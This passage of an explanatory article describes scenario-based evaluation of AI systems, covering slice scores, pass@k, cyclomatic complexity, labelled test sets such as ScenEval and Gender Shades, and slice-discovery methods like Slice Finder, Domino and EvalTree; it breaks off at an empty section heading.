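# Scenario-based evaluation of AI systems: testing by source, topic and complexity

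## What scenario-based evaluation is and how slice scores work

Scenario-based evaluation is a way of testing an AI system in which the tester groups questions by a shared feature, such as source, topic or complexity, and scores the system separately on each group. The method is older than language models, the systems that write text or code in reply to a request, and people began using it with them fairly recently.

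Test results usually reach the public as one average for a whole test. A system that scores 75% may get three-quarters of the questions right on every subject, or it may be close to perfect on simple requests and fail most of the hard ones. Buyers and developers need to know which, but they cannot tell from the average.

### Test items, attributes and slices

A *test item* is one question or task in a test set, together with a way to mark the answer. Take a small programming task: write a Python function that returns the first negative number in a list, or `None` if the list has no negative number. To turn this request into a test item, the tester adds some automatic checks. One check runs the function on the list 4, −2, −7 and expects −2. Another runs it on an empty list and expects `None`. Many test sets also store a *reference solution*, which is a human-written answer to the task. This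 one is five lines long:

```python
def first_negative(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            return n
    return None
```

An *attribute* is a recorded property of a test item. For example, the tester might record that a task came from a textbook, is about loops, and has a reference solution with a complexity of 3 (defined below). A *slice* is all the items that share one attribute value, such as every textbook task, or a combination of values, such as every textbook task about loops. The *slice score* is the average result over those items, and the *overall score* is the average over every item in the test set. A system's *profile* is the set of its slice scores.

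The same vocabulary also applies outside programming. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. On a test set of 16 applicants, the model is right about 13, or 81%. When the results are sliced by sex, it is right about all seven women and six of the nine men, so all three mistakes concern men.

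A *scenario* is a situation in which someone uses the system, and a slice is the part of the test set that represents it. For example, a slice of textbook tasks represents the scenario of a student working through textbook exercises. How well the slice represents the scenario depends on which tasks the tester collected.

### Where the word "scenario" comes from

The term "scenario" came to AI testing from software engineering and from safety tests for road vehicles. In software engineering, a use case describes how a person or another system uses a program to reach a goal, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) defines a scenario as an operational situation within a use case. For conventional software, a scenario is typically a fixed sequence of steps, such as inserting a card, typing a code and asking for an amount. The tester turns it into a test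 by choosing specific values for the card, the code and the amount.

Scenarios for automated vehicles also unfold over time. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) uses a definition from Ulbrich and colleagues that requires at least two scenes, each describing the road, the moving objects and the state of the participants at one moment. According to *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022), the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 require scenarios as part of validation. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) combines the two traditions by defining a driving scenario as a description of a potential use case of the vehicle. It also accepts that no definition of "scenario" is correct for every field.

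Using a language model often involves no sequence of events to describe. A programmer, for example, types a request and receives a program. Paul and colleagues therefore use "scenario" to mean a category of queries that represent the same operational situation, such as questions about multi-threading from working programmers. A vehicle tester can create another test of a braking scenario by changing the speeds and distances in a simulator, but a language model tester needs more items from the right category and a record of which items belong to it.

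### Marking the answer: pass@1

For programming tasks, the usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which the first generated program passes all its tests. If the first program passes on 150 of 200 tasks, pass@1 is 75%. Tasks get no partial credit, so a version of `first_negative` that works on every list except the empty one fails the whole task if one of the tests uses an empty list.

Running a program is a better test of whether it works than comparing its text with the reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of text similarity to the reference solution.

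Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* generated programs is correct. To estimate it with less noise, Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs for each task, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated for each task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs are wrong. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, so a task where 34 of the 200 programs pass scores 0.17. The test set's pass@1 is the average of these scores over all tasks.

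The score depends heavily on the number after the @. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of the 164 tasks in that study with one program per task and 70.2% with a hundred. Results also varied widely between tasks. For three sample tasks, the chance that a single program from Codex would pass was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average, about 0.36, does not describe any of the three tasks well.

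### Counting cyclomatic complexity

*Cyclomatic complexity* is a common measure for slicing programming tasks by complexity. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) defined it as the number of independent paths through a program and proved that, for ordinary structured code, it equals the number of decisions plus one. A 1996 testing guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the amount of decision logic in a piece of code.

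For `first_negative`, the count goes as follows:

- start at 1;
- add 1 for the `for` line, where the program either takes another number or leaves the loop;
- add 1 for the `if` line, where the number either is or is not negative.

The two `return` lines aren't decision points, so they add nothing and the total is 3. Three inputs show the three paths. An empty list skips the loop, a list containing only −2 enters the loop and returns immediately, and a list containing only 5 finishes the loop and then returns. A condition with two parts, such as `if n < 0 and n > -10`, would add 2, because it is equivalent to one `if` inside another.

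Cyclomatic complexity doesn't depend on length, so adding ten lines of plain arithmetic would leave the function at 3. McCabe gives the example of a 50-line program made up of 25 consecutive `if` statements, which has about 33.5 million possible paths. Its cyclomatic complexity is only 26, because the measure counts a basic set of paths that can be combined to form all the others. McCabe advised programmers to keep each module at 10 or below, a limit he called reasonable "but not magical".

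Two features of the measure affect how a tester should read a complexity slice. The first is that the number belongs to a particular solution, and a task may have several. A Python programmer could replace the body of `first_negative` with one line:

```python
return next((n for n in numbers if n < 0), None)
```

The counting rule in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) adds 1 for a compact loop of this kind and nothing for the filter inside it, so the new version scores 2, even though the request to the model has not changed. The same thing happens in real test sets. One textbook task in ScenEval has two reference solutions, with complexities of 4 and 3.

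Evaluators also choose the boundaries between complexity bands. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) classes functions with a cyclomatic complexity of 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 or more as high. It also measures how deeply decisions are nested, and uses the higher band when the two measures disagree. `first_negative` has an `if` inside a `for`, so its depth is 2, which moves it from low to medium.

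### How slice scores make up the overall score

When every item belongs to exactly one slice, the overall score is the sum of the slice scores, each weighted by the slice's share of the items:

overall score = sum over all slices of (items in the slice ÷ items in the test set) × slice score

Multiplying a slice's score by its number of items gives the number of correct answers in that slice. Adding these numbers across all the slices gives the number of correct answers in the whole test.

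Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues gave two language models 300 Python functions and asked what each function would return for a given input. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, was right on 93.52% of the 108 low-complexity functions, 52.78% of the 72 high-complexity functions and 78.33% of all 300. These scores correspond to 101, 38 and 235 correct answers. The remaining 96 correct answers must come from the 120 medium-complexity functions, so the score for that slice is 80%. In the overall score, the low, medium and high slices have weights of 36%, 40% and 24%, which reflect only how many functions of each kind the researchers collected.

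Those weights can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose a test has 700 easy items and 300 hard ones, but a user's work is 20% easy and 80% hard.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Overall score on the test | Expected score for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 74% | 64% |

On the test, model A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75, and model B scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. With the user's weights, A scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, and B scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. The published ranking puts A first by one point, but B is 14 points better for this user. The models tie when exactly a third of the items are hard. If the test's author had replaced 40 of the easy items with hard ones, B would have ranked first.

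Miah and Zhu (2024), in *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools*, point out that senior developers tend to bring more complicated tasks than junior ones, and that front-end developers, back-end developers and data analysts each need different kinds of code. No single set of weights suits them all. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, state that no code-generation benchmark is claimed to match the mix of coding problems in the real world. A profile lets each user apply their own weights, but the calculation makes the substantial assumption that the user's hard tasks resemble the hard items in the test.

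A reversal also requires that each model lead on at least one slice. In the study of 300 functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat CodeLlama in every band, by 93.52% to 87.04% in the low band, 80% to about 69% in the medium band and 52.78% to 47.22% in the high band. No mix of the three bands would put CodeLlama ahead. A user can tell from the profile how far to trust DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on complex code, but would choose it over CodeLlama either way.

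### Overlapping slices and combinations

The weighted sum works only for slices that *partition* the test set, meaning that each item falls into exactly one slice. Complexity bands do this as long as each item has a single complexity value. Topics often do not, since a task like `first_negative` involves both loops and lists. In a test set of 100 items, 60 might involve loops and 60 might involve lists, with 20 involving both. Applying the formula to these two topics would give a model that answered every item correctly an overall score of 120%. Each topic score is still valid by itself.

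Overlap between slices can also make one fault look like several. In the loan example of Godfrey and colleagues, the model scores 50% on men aged 30 to 50 and 50% on men of European ethnicity. Each slice has four applicants and two mistakes, but together they contain only three mistakes, because two applicants belong to both slices and the model is wrong about one of them.

Adding up the slice sizes is a quick way to check for overlaps or counting errors. Miah and Zhu label 351 tasks in the R programming language by difficulty, and their 130 easy, 126 medium and 95 hard tasks add up to 351. The counts for their six types of code add up to 359. The excess of eight comes entirely from one of their six source textbooks, and since they describe giving each task a single type, a counting error seems more likely than a real overlap.

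Combining attributes gives a more detailed picture than using one at a time, but it leaves fewer items in each slice. With 3 sources, 20 topics and 5 complexity bands, there are 3 × 20 × 5 = 300 cells, each a slice with one source, one topic and one band. A test set of 3,000 items would have an average of ten per cell. Counting slices that leave one or more attributes open, such as textbook tasks on loops at any complexity, raises the number to 4 × 21 × 6 = 504, including the full test set. Adding an attribute with ten values, such as the year of the question, would turn the 300 cells into 3,000.

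Real items do not spread evenly over the cells. The 300 functions that Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues used come from five sources and fall into three complexity bands. Five of the 15 cells are empty, because three sources supplied no high-complexity functions and the other two supplied no low-complexity ones. A low score on high-complexity functions could therefore be partly due to their source, a problem known as confounding.

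Researchers disagree about how to find a system's weaknesses. Some label the items in advance, as above, while others let a program search for weak groups, which is called slice discovery. Others measure general ability and item difficulty instead, or change one feature of an item at a time to see whether the answer changes. Researchers also disagree about whether complexity itself causes failures, whether a low slice score reflects a real weakness, whether it predicts performance in use, and whether acting on it helps.

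## The case for labelling test items in advance

No test set matches every user's mix of tasks. Supporters of labelling in advance therefore want test authors to record each item's source, topic, difficulty and other attributes, and to keep the model's result on each item. Users can then select the items that resemble their own work and calculate a score on just those items from the stored results, without running the model again.

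### One run, many slices

Miah and Zhu argue for labelling test items in advance when evaluating tools that write code. Building and running a separate test set for every kind of user would be expensive, and the sets would overlap. A hard statistics task, for example, belongs in a set of hard tasks, a set of statistics tasks and a set of hard statistics tasks. With labels, the tester runs the task once and uses the result in all three.

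Labelling test items in advance saves the most work when a person has to judge the answers, as in Miah and Zhu's own study of ChatGPT and the R programming language. A master's student in data analytics who had never used ChatGPT worked through 100 tasks drawn at random from the 351 the researchers had labelled. The student could revise each request until the answer was good enough, up to a limit of ten attempts, and then rated the final answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, readability and conciseness. Because the tasks were already labelled, Miah and Zhu could split these results by difficulty and by type of code without any new requests or ratings.

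The student averaged 1.61 attempts and 47 seconds per task, and 72 tasks took only one attempt. As tasks went from easy to medium to hard, ratings fell, and attempts and time rose. The type of code made less difference. General programming tasks scored highest, at 38.08 out of 40, and chart-drawing tasks scored lowest, at 36.43. Chart-drawing tasks also took the most attempts and time. However, with one tester and about 17 tasks per type, a gap of less than two points is weak evidence.

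Labels can also be wrong. Miah and Zhu assigned theirs by hand and list labelling errors among the threats to their results. They call a task hard when it needs complex data structures and algorithms. One task they labelled hard is to create a list containing two matrices, a vector and a number, copy the list with an extra element, and check that element's type. The textbook's answer is five lines long, so another labeller might well have called the task medium.

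Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, extend the argument to all kinds of AI systems. They point out that an average depends on a decision about how much each task matters. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task on understanding sports the same weight in its overall score as a task on cause and effect. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. One AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six found.

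In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell applies the same reasoning to legal work. A law firm cannot learn from a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam which questions ChatGPT got wrong, or whether such questions come up often in the firm's cases.

Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to do four things:

- break scores down by features that they expect, or know, to affect performance, and explain any averaging;
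- design tests that vary those features systematically, with labels on every item;
- publish the result for every item;
- publish the items' labels and other details.

Outsiders can calculate scores for their own slices of a test only if evaluators publish the result for each item, and few do. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Without item results, outsiders have to trust the published average or pay to run the test again, which costs more as models and test sets grow.

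### Gender Shades: what the average hid

The best-known example of subgroup reporting is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a photo of a face as male or female. The researchers collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six standard skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The error rates were as follows.

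| | Share of people | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's system misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers needed labels for both gender and skin tone to find that higher error rate.

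The overall score also depended heavily on who was in the test set. In IJB-A, a US government set of face photos, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error rate on that mix would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%. Buolamwini and Gebru had to add skin-type labels to IJB-A themselves before they could work out these percentages.

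Labelling the photos by country helped the researchers check whether the errors came from the photos rather than the faces, since photos from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose photos were consistent in quality and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's system made no mistakes on the other South African members.

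### ScenEval: 12,864 labelled programming tasks

ScenEval applies the method to code generation on a much larger scale than the R study. Paul and colleagues collected 12,864 Java tasks: 1,306 from four textbooks, 1,058 from the tutorial site W3Resource and 10,500 from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They extracted and labelled the textbook tasks by hand and used scripts for the two websites. They removed Stack Overflow questions that did not ask for code, but kept the original wording of the rest so that the model would be tested on requests as programmers write them.

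Each task is a structured record. In simplified form, the record for one textbook exercise looks like this:

```json
{
  "title": "The ComparableCircle class",
  "source": {"type": "textbook",
             "chapter": "Abstract Classes and Interfaces"},
  "topics": ["Abstract Classes", "Interfaces"],
  "language": "Java",
  "reference_solutions": [
    {"from": "textbook", "cyclomatic": 4, "cognitive": 3},
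    {"from": "website", "cyclomatic": 3, "cognitive": 2, "lines": 30}
  ]
}
```

The full record also contains the task description, an identifier and a version number. A task can have several sources, topics and reference solutions. The record gives each solution's cyclomatic complexity, number of lines and *cognitive complexity*, which measures how hard code is to follow and gives extra weight to nested decisions. A program calculates all three complexity measures, which avoids the disagreements that arise when people label difficulty by hand.

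A tester can filter tasks by source, topic, complexity and year, and can combine these filters. For example, to test a model on programmers' recent questions about threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), the tester filters by topic, then source, then year. The filters run in Morphy, a tool for automating software tests, which also sends the tasks to the model and collects the programs it writes.

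#### Two sets of tests

ScenEval needs tests for thousands of tasks, so Paul and colleagues generate them with EvoSuite, a tool that reads Java code and writes tests that match its behaviour. For every task, EvoSuite writes one set of tests from the reference solution and another from the model's program. The researchers discard any test that fails on the program it came from, then run both sets on both programs. The model's program counts as correct only if both programs pass every remaining test.

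Tests based on the reference solution show whether the model left something out, but they can miss behaviour it added, which tests based on the model's own program can reveal. Suppose a model writes a Java version of `first_negative` that works properly except that it returns 0 for any list beginning with 999. Tests based on the reference solution would probably never try such a list, because nothing in that code treats 999 specially. Tests based on the model's program probably would, because EvoSuite aims to exercise every branch of the code it is given. The reference solution would then fail one of those tests, which reveals the extra behaviour.

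This method uses the reference solution to define a correct answer. For example, if the request does not specify what to return when a list has no negative number, a model that makes a reasonable choice still fails if the reference solution makes a different one. An error in the reference solution can also make a correct program fail. Both problems are more likely for Stack Overflow tasks, because nobody has edited the questions or tested the answers.

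#### What ChatGPT's profile showed

Paul and colleagues tested ChatGPT on separate sets of textbook and real-world tasks, counting the tutorial site's exercises as textbook tasks. Its pass@1 was 75.64% on textbook tasks and 67.07% on Stack Overflow questions. The average share of tests passed per task was higher, at 82.4% and 74.34%, because this measure gives partial credit. These scores describe a system several generations old, but they show how the method works. Weighted by the number of tasks of each kind in ScenEval, the two pass@1 scores would give an overall score of 68.6%, which would understate ChatGPT's performance by about seven points for a student who asks only textbook questions.

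Part of the gap between the two sources may come from the marking, because the Stack Overflow answers were untested. The source label therefore identifies a difference but doesn't explain it.

The topic results are less precise. The results section lists ChatGPT's weakest topics as streams, multi-threading, lambda expressions and data structures, while the abstract lists multi-threading, data structure algorithms and recursive methods. Only multi-threading and data structures are clearly on both lists.

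ChatGPT's score also fell as cyclomatic complexity rose. Paul and colleagues checked whether this was only because some topics have more complicated tasks than others. They divided each of the weakest topics into complexity bands and found that the score fell with complexity in each one. They concluded that the overall decline was not a coincidence. Their result makes topic an unlikely explanation, although other properties of complex tasks could still be responsible.

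Paul and colleagues do not report error margins or the number of tasks behind each topic and complexity score, so a reader cannot tell whether a score is based on 200 tasks or five. This matters most for the check within topics, because dividing a single topic into complexity bands can leave few tasks in each.

When ChatGPT's program was correct, it had a higher cyclomatic complexity than the reference solution on 61% of tasks and a lower one on 26%. When its program was wrong, it had a higher complexity on 28% of tasks and a lower one on 44%. This may be because the wrong programs left out decisions that the task required, such as a check for a special case.

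### Code smells: comparing each slice with human code

A low score on a slice can mean that the model is bad at that kind of task or that everyone is bad at it. A later study of *code smells* by Paul and colleagues distinguishes between the two by also measuring human code in every slice. Code smells are signs of poor design that make a program harder to maintain even if it works.

The researchers drew 1,000 tasks from ScenEval, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, and gave them to four models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex and Falcon-7B. They then ran three standard checking tools on the models' programs and on the reference solutions, and counted how often each program broke a rule. For any slice, they calculated:

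increase rate = (smells per model program − smells per human program) ÷ smells per human program

Human programs had an average of 19.4 smells. The models' averages ranged from 27.6 for Falcon (42% higher) to 35.8 for Codex (85% higher). With 1,000 programs per model, these overall differences are far too large to be due to chance.

However, most of the increase comes from errors in indentation, the spaces at the start of each line. These averaged 20.7 per program for the models and 11.1 for the human authors, and the difference accounts for 78% of the extra smells. Without them, the models' average increase falls from 63% to 32%. Automatic formatting tools correct indentation in seconds, so the headline figure overstates how much harder the models' code would be to maintain.

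#### Topics

The human baseline changes which topic looks worst. The table shows four of the 25 topics, with the average for the four models.

| Topic | Smells per human program | Smells per model program | Increase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic exercises | 1.96 | 2.51 | 28% |
| Regular expressions | 5.65 | 4.68 | −17% |
| Encapsulation | 3.64 | 8.68 | 139% |
| Inheritance | 6.91 | 9.00 | 30% |

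Both the models and human programmers produce the most code smells on inheritance, and the models' increase over human code there is close to their increase on basic exercises. The models fall furthest behind humans on encapsulation, which means keeping a program's internal data private. They do better than humans on regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

These topic figures should be treated with caution, because topics had between five and 79 tasks each and Paul and colleagues give no error margins. The figures also conflict with the overall results. The numbers of tasks per topic add up to exactly 1,000, so each task has a single topic and the overall average must lie between the lowest and highest topic averages. Yet human code averages 19.4 smells overall and no more than 6.91 on any topic. Even leaving out indentation, the overall average would be about 8.3. The topic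 figures may be based on a different way of counting, but Paul and colleagues do not explain the difference.

#### Complexity

Code smells increase with cyclomatic complexity in human code as well as in code from all four models. The correlation (how closely two quantities follow each other, on a scale from −1 to 1) is 0.93 for human code and between 0.95 and nearly 1 for the models. Without the human baseline, an evaluator could easily have blamed the models for a pattern that also appears in human code.

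The study is inconsistent about whether the gap between models and people is larger on complex tasks. According to its abstract, the increase in smells is greater for more complex tasks. But the results section reports "no clear evidence" that the increase rate is related to complexity (Observation 8).

Both statements can be true if they refer to different quantities. Suppose human programs have 10 smells on simple tasks and 20 on complex ones, and a model's programs have 16 and 32. The number of extra smells doubles from 6 to 12, but the increase rate is 60% in both cases. The results fit this pattern, since Paul and colleagues also report that smells rise more slowly with complexity in human code than in any model's code.

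The abstract is still misleading. It gives every other increase as a percentage of the human baseline, so readers will take the sentence about complexity the same way, and the results do not support that reading. The study does support the claim that the models' code had more smells than human code at every level of complexity, by a proportion that did not clearly change. The range of complexity was also narrow, since no task in the sample scored above 6 and McCabe's recommended limit for a single module was 10.

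A low code smell count is not enough to recommend a model. Falcon had the fewest smells of the four models, but only 47% of its programs passed all their tests, compared with 74.3% for Gemini Pro. Falcon's wrong programs also had fewer smells than its correct ones (23.7 against 32.1).

### HELM and FLAME: other ways to build in the labels

ScenEval contains tasks of one kind, labelled in detail. HELM, a large evaluation project from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers many kinds of task. It defines a scenario as a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as judging whether a comment is toxic (the task) on a website's comment pages (the domain) in English (the language). *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HELM study tested 30 language models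 on 42 scenarios, using seven measures that included accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

In HELM's software, a scenario is usually an existing dataset. The project's documentation, CRFM's *Scenarios*, lists many with a setting for choosing part of the data. For instance, testers can limit a set of online comments to one of eight demographic groups, or a set of Arabic exam questions to one subject.

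These settings work like labels, but each dataset has its own. A tester cannot apply the same complexity filter to the comments and the exam questions, and two HELM scenarios may differ in task, domain, source and style all at once. ScenEval's common labels allow closer comparisons, though only within Java programming. HELM's developers released their results item by item, so outsiders can add labels that the original datasets lack. Burnell and colleagues cite this release as an example for others to follow.

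Both projects depend on existing tasks. If textbooks contain few complex exercises on a topic, the slice for that topic and complexity will be small or empty. Islam and colleagues address this problem with FLAME, a system that generates new items for every part of a subject and labels them as it does so.

An expert first chooses textbooks that cover the subject. Each chapter defines a skill, and related chapters form a broader area. For each problem, a language model works out solution steps from the chapter, then writes a multiple-choice question that requires them. A second model checks the steps and the answer, and sends faulty questions back for repair. Checking a worked solution is easier than solving a problem from scratch, which should make the stored answers more reliable. Each finished problem is labelled with its skill, its area and the kind of thinking it requires, such as applying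 a method or evaluating a claim.

Islam and colleagues spent $515 producing 1,854 problems in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from 84 chapters. Experts checked a random sample of 202 and found three wrong answers, all in machine learning. They also reviewed problems that strong models had got wrong. The whole review took 118 hours, so checking the problems took far more work than generating them.

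The problems cover their subjects more evenly than older test sets do. Islam and colleagues measure this with a score that reaches 1 when every skill has the same number of problems. Their machine learning set scores 0.98. In two widely used test sets, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, the machine learning questions score 0.81 and 0.68. Some of the difference is due to size, since MMLU-Pro has only 85 such questions and Humanity's Last Exam has 21, which can cover at most 21 skills.

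The researchers then tested 12 models and found differences that the averages did not show. Among the open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did well in most areas of machine learning but came last in online and sequential learning, where a system learns from data that arrives over time. Rankings on individual skills often differed from the overall ranking, though some of those differences could be due to chance, since there were only 22 problems per chapter on average.

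Islam and colleagues kept only hard problems in FLAME because easier ones did little to distinguish the models, so a user with mostly simple questions has no slice to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both were also tested. If the test shares their blind spots, their profiles could look better than they should.

### Failures that nobody thought to label

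The main objection to labelling in advance is that it can only find weaknesses someone thought to look for. ScenEval, for example, has no label for how vague a request is. If a model fails mainly on vague requests, those failures will be spread across topics and complexity bands, and no slice score will show the cause. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognizing ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the photo. Someone labelling those images in advance would probably have recorded the type of ship or the colour of the horse, but not the watermark.

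Adding labels helps only up to a point. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that each label takes work and leaves fewer test items in each group, and that deciding which features to label takes time and expertise.

Supporters of labelling in advance argue that evaluators can still add labels after testing begins. If the items and the result on each one are published, anyone who suspects a new cause of failure can label the items for it later. For example, a researcher who suspected that vague requests cause failures could rate how vaguely each ScenEval task is worded, then use the stored results to compare scores on vague and clear tasks. Evaluators can also use statistical methods to look for features that predict failure and could serve as labels.

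Supporters can also point out that anyone who searches hundreds of small groups after a test will find some with low scores by luck alone. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the important features before looking at the results, where possible. A labelled slice also has a clear meaning from the start. Buolamwini and Gebru could tell the three companies whose faces their systems misclassified, and a company could respond by collecting more photos of darker-skinned women.

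The reply works less well when nobody can say what the failures have in common. In the breast cancer study, the researchers knew which cancers all six radiologists had found and the AI system had missed, but they could not easily explain why.

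## The case for finding weak slices automatically

Supporters of slice discovery argue that the failures nobody thought to label may matter most, so a program should search for them.

The number of possible slices is another reason to use a program. A dataset with 15 attributes of ten values each has 150 slices defined by one value, 10,500 defined by two and 455,000 defined by three. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that model developers often don't know which slices matter, even after exploring the data for a long time.

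A useful program for finding weak slices must check that each low-scoring group is large enough to matter and that its score is unlikely to be due to chance. It must also describe the group in terms that a person can act on.

### Slice Finder: searching combinations of attributes

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder for data in tables, where every item already has recorded attributes. In one example, a model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its errors with log loss, which is 0 for a perfect model and about 0.69 for one that always gives both answers a 50% chance. The average loss over 30,000 people was 0.35, but it was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

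A slice in Slice Finder is a *conjunction*, which means a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". The search runs from general to specific:

1. The program divides numerical attributes such as age into ranges, then forms every slice that has a single condition.
2. It calculates how much worse the model does inside each slice than outside it, and compares the difference with a minimum set by the user.
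3. It tests the slices that reach the minimum for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and reports those that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each slice that failed either check, leaves out any new slice that lies inside a reported one, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. It stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to try.

The measure in step 2 is the *effect size*:

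effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the two average losses differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the census example, people in professional jobs had a higher loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28). This is because each slice is compared with everyone outside it, and people outside the professional jobs had a loss of about 0.33, while women had a loss of only 0.22.

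Starting with general slices keeps the descriptions short and the groups large. If a model does badly on German customers, the user sees one result instead of a dozen about German customers of different ages. But one very weak subgroup can make a broad slice weak enough to be reported, and the search then stops before it reaches the subgroup.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing* to limit false discoveries, which are slices that look weak only by chance. The method treats the risk of a false discovery as a budget. Tests use up the budget, and each significant result adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen share, such as 5%, of the expected number of all discoveries. Standard corrections either require the number of tests in advance or become very strict as that number grows, whereas alpha-investing lets a user keep asking for more slices. Slice Finder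 uses its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real.

The first five slices Slice Finder reported from the census data were married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463, 0.52), wives (1,406, 0.46) and two groups each defined by one exact amount of capital gains (94 people, 0.87, and 67 people, 0.94). The husbands and wives add up to 13,869, so the first three slices are almost certainly one finding about the same people. Slice Finder reported them separately because it removes a slice as redundant only when its conditions include all those of a slice already reported, and "husband" and "married" are values of different attributes.

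Slice Finder saves the user from choosing combinations of attributes, but someone must still have recorded those attributes, and they need to mean something to the user. On a set of credit card transactions with anonymous column names, one of the slices it found was "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00".

### Domino: grouping errors in images

Photos rarely come with the detailed attributes that a method like Slice Finder searches. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, describes Domino, a 2022 method that groups the images themselves. It first uses a model called CLIP to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino then groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction, so mistakes of one kind tend to end up together. CLIP can also embed text, so Domino compares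 each group with many candidate phrases and picks the closest as a description. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried it on a widely used image model that made 155 mistakes when detecting cars in 50,000 photos. The groups it found included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars, police vehicles, and one whose images had nothing obvious in common.

To measure how often Domino misses a weakness, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained thousands of models to fail on slices they had chosen. For example, they trained a model to detect neckties on photos in which glasses and neckties usually appeared together. The model was right about 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino found this slice and described it correctly. Across all the models, however, it missed more than 60% of the chosen slices, though it did better than every other method in the comparison.

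### EvalTree: a tree of skills

Test items for language models often have no attributes beyond a broad subject. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply more detailed attributes. Its method, EvalTree, arranges the items of a test set in a tree of skills and looks for the parts where a system does badly.

The main example is MATH, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Nobody had labelled the problems with these skills beforehand.

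#### Building the tree

EvalTree builds the tree in four stages:

1. **Naming.** A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill needed, leaving out the details of the particular question.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
3. **Clustering.** A program divides the items into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way until no further division separates the items well.
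4. **Summarizing.** Working upwards from the single items, the language model writes a description of each group that covers the descriptions of the groups below it.

Each group is a *node* of the tree. The top node contains the whole test set, and each node's children (the nodes directly below it) divide its items without overlap. Every node is a slice with a description, and a user can move down the tree from broad skills to narrow ones.

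#### Picking out the weak nodes

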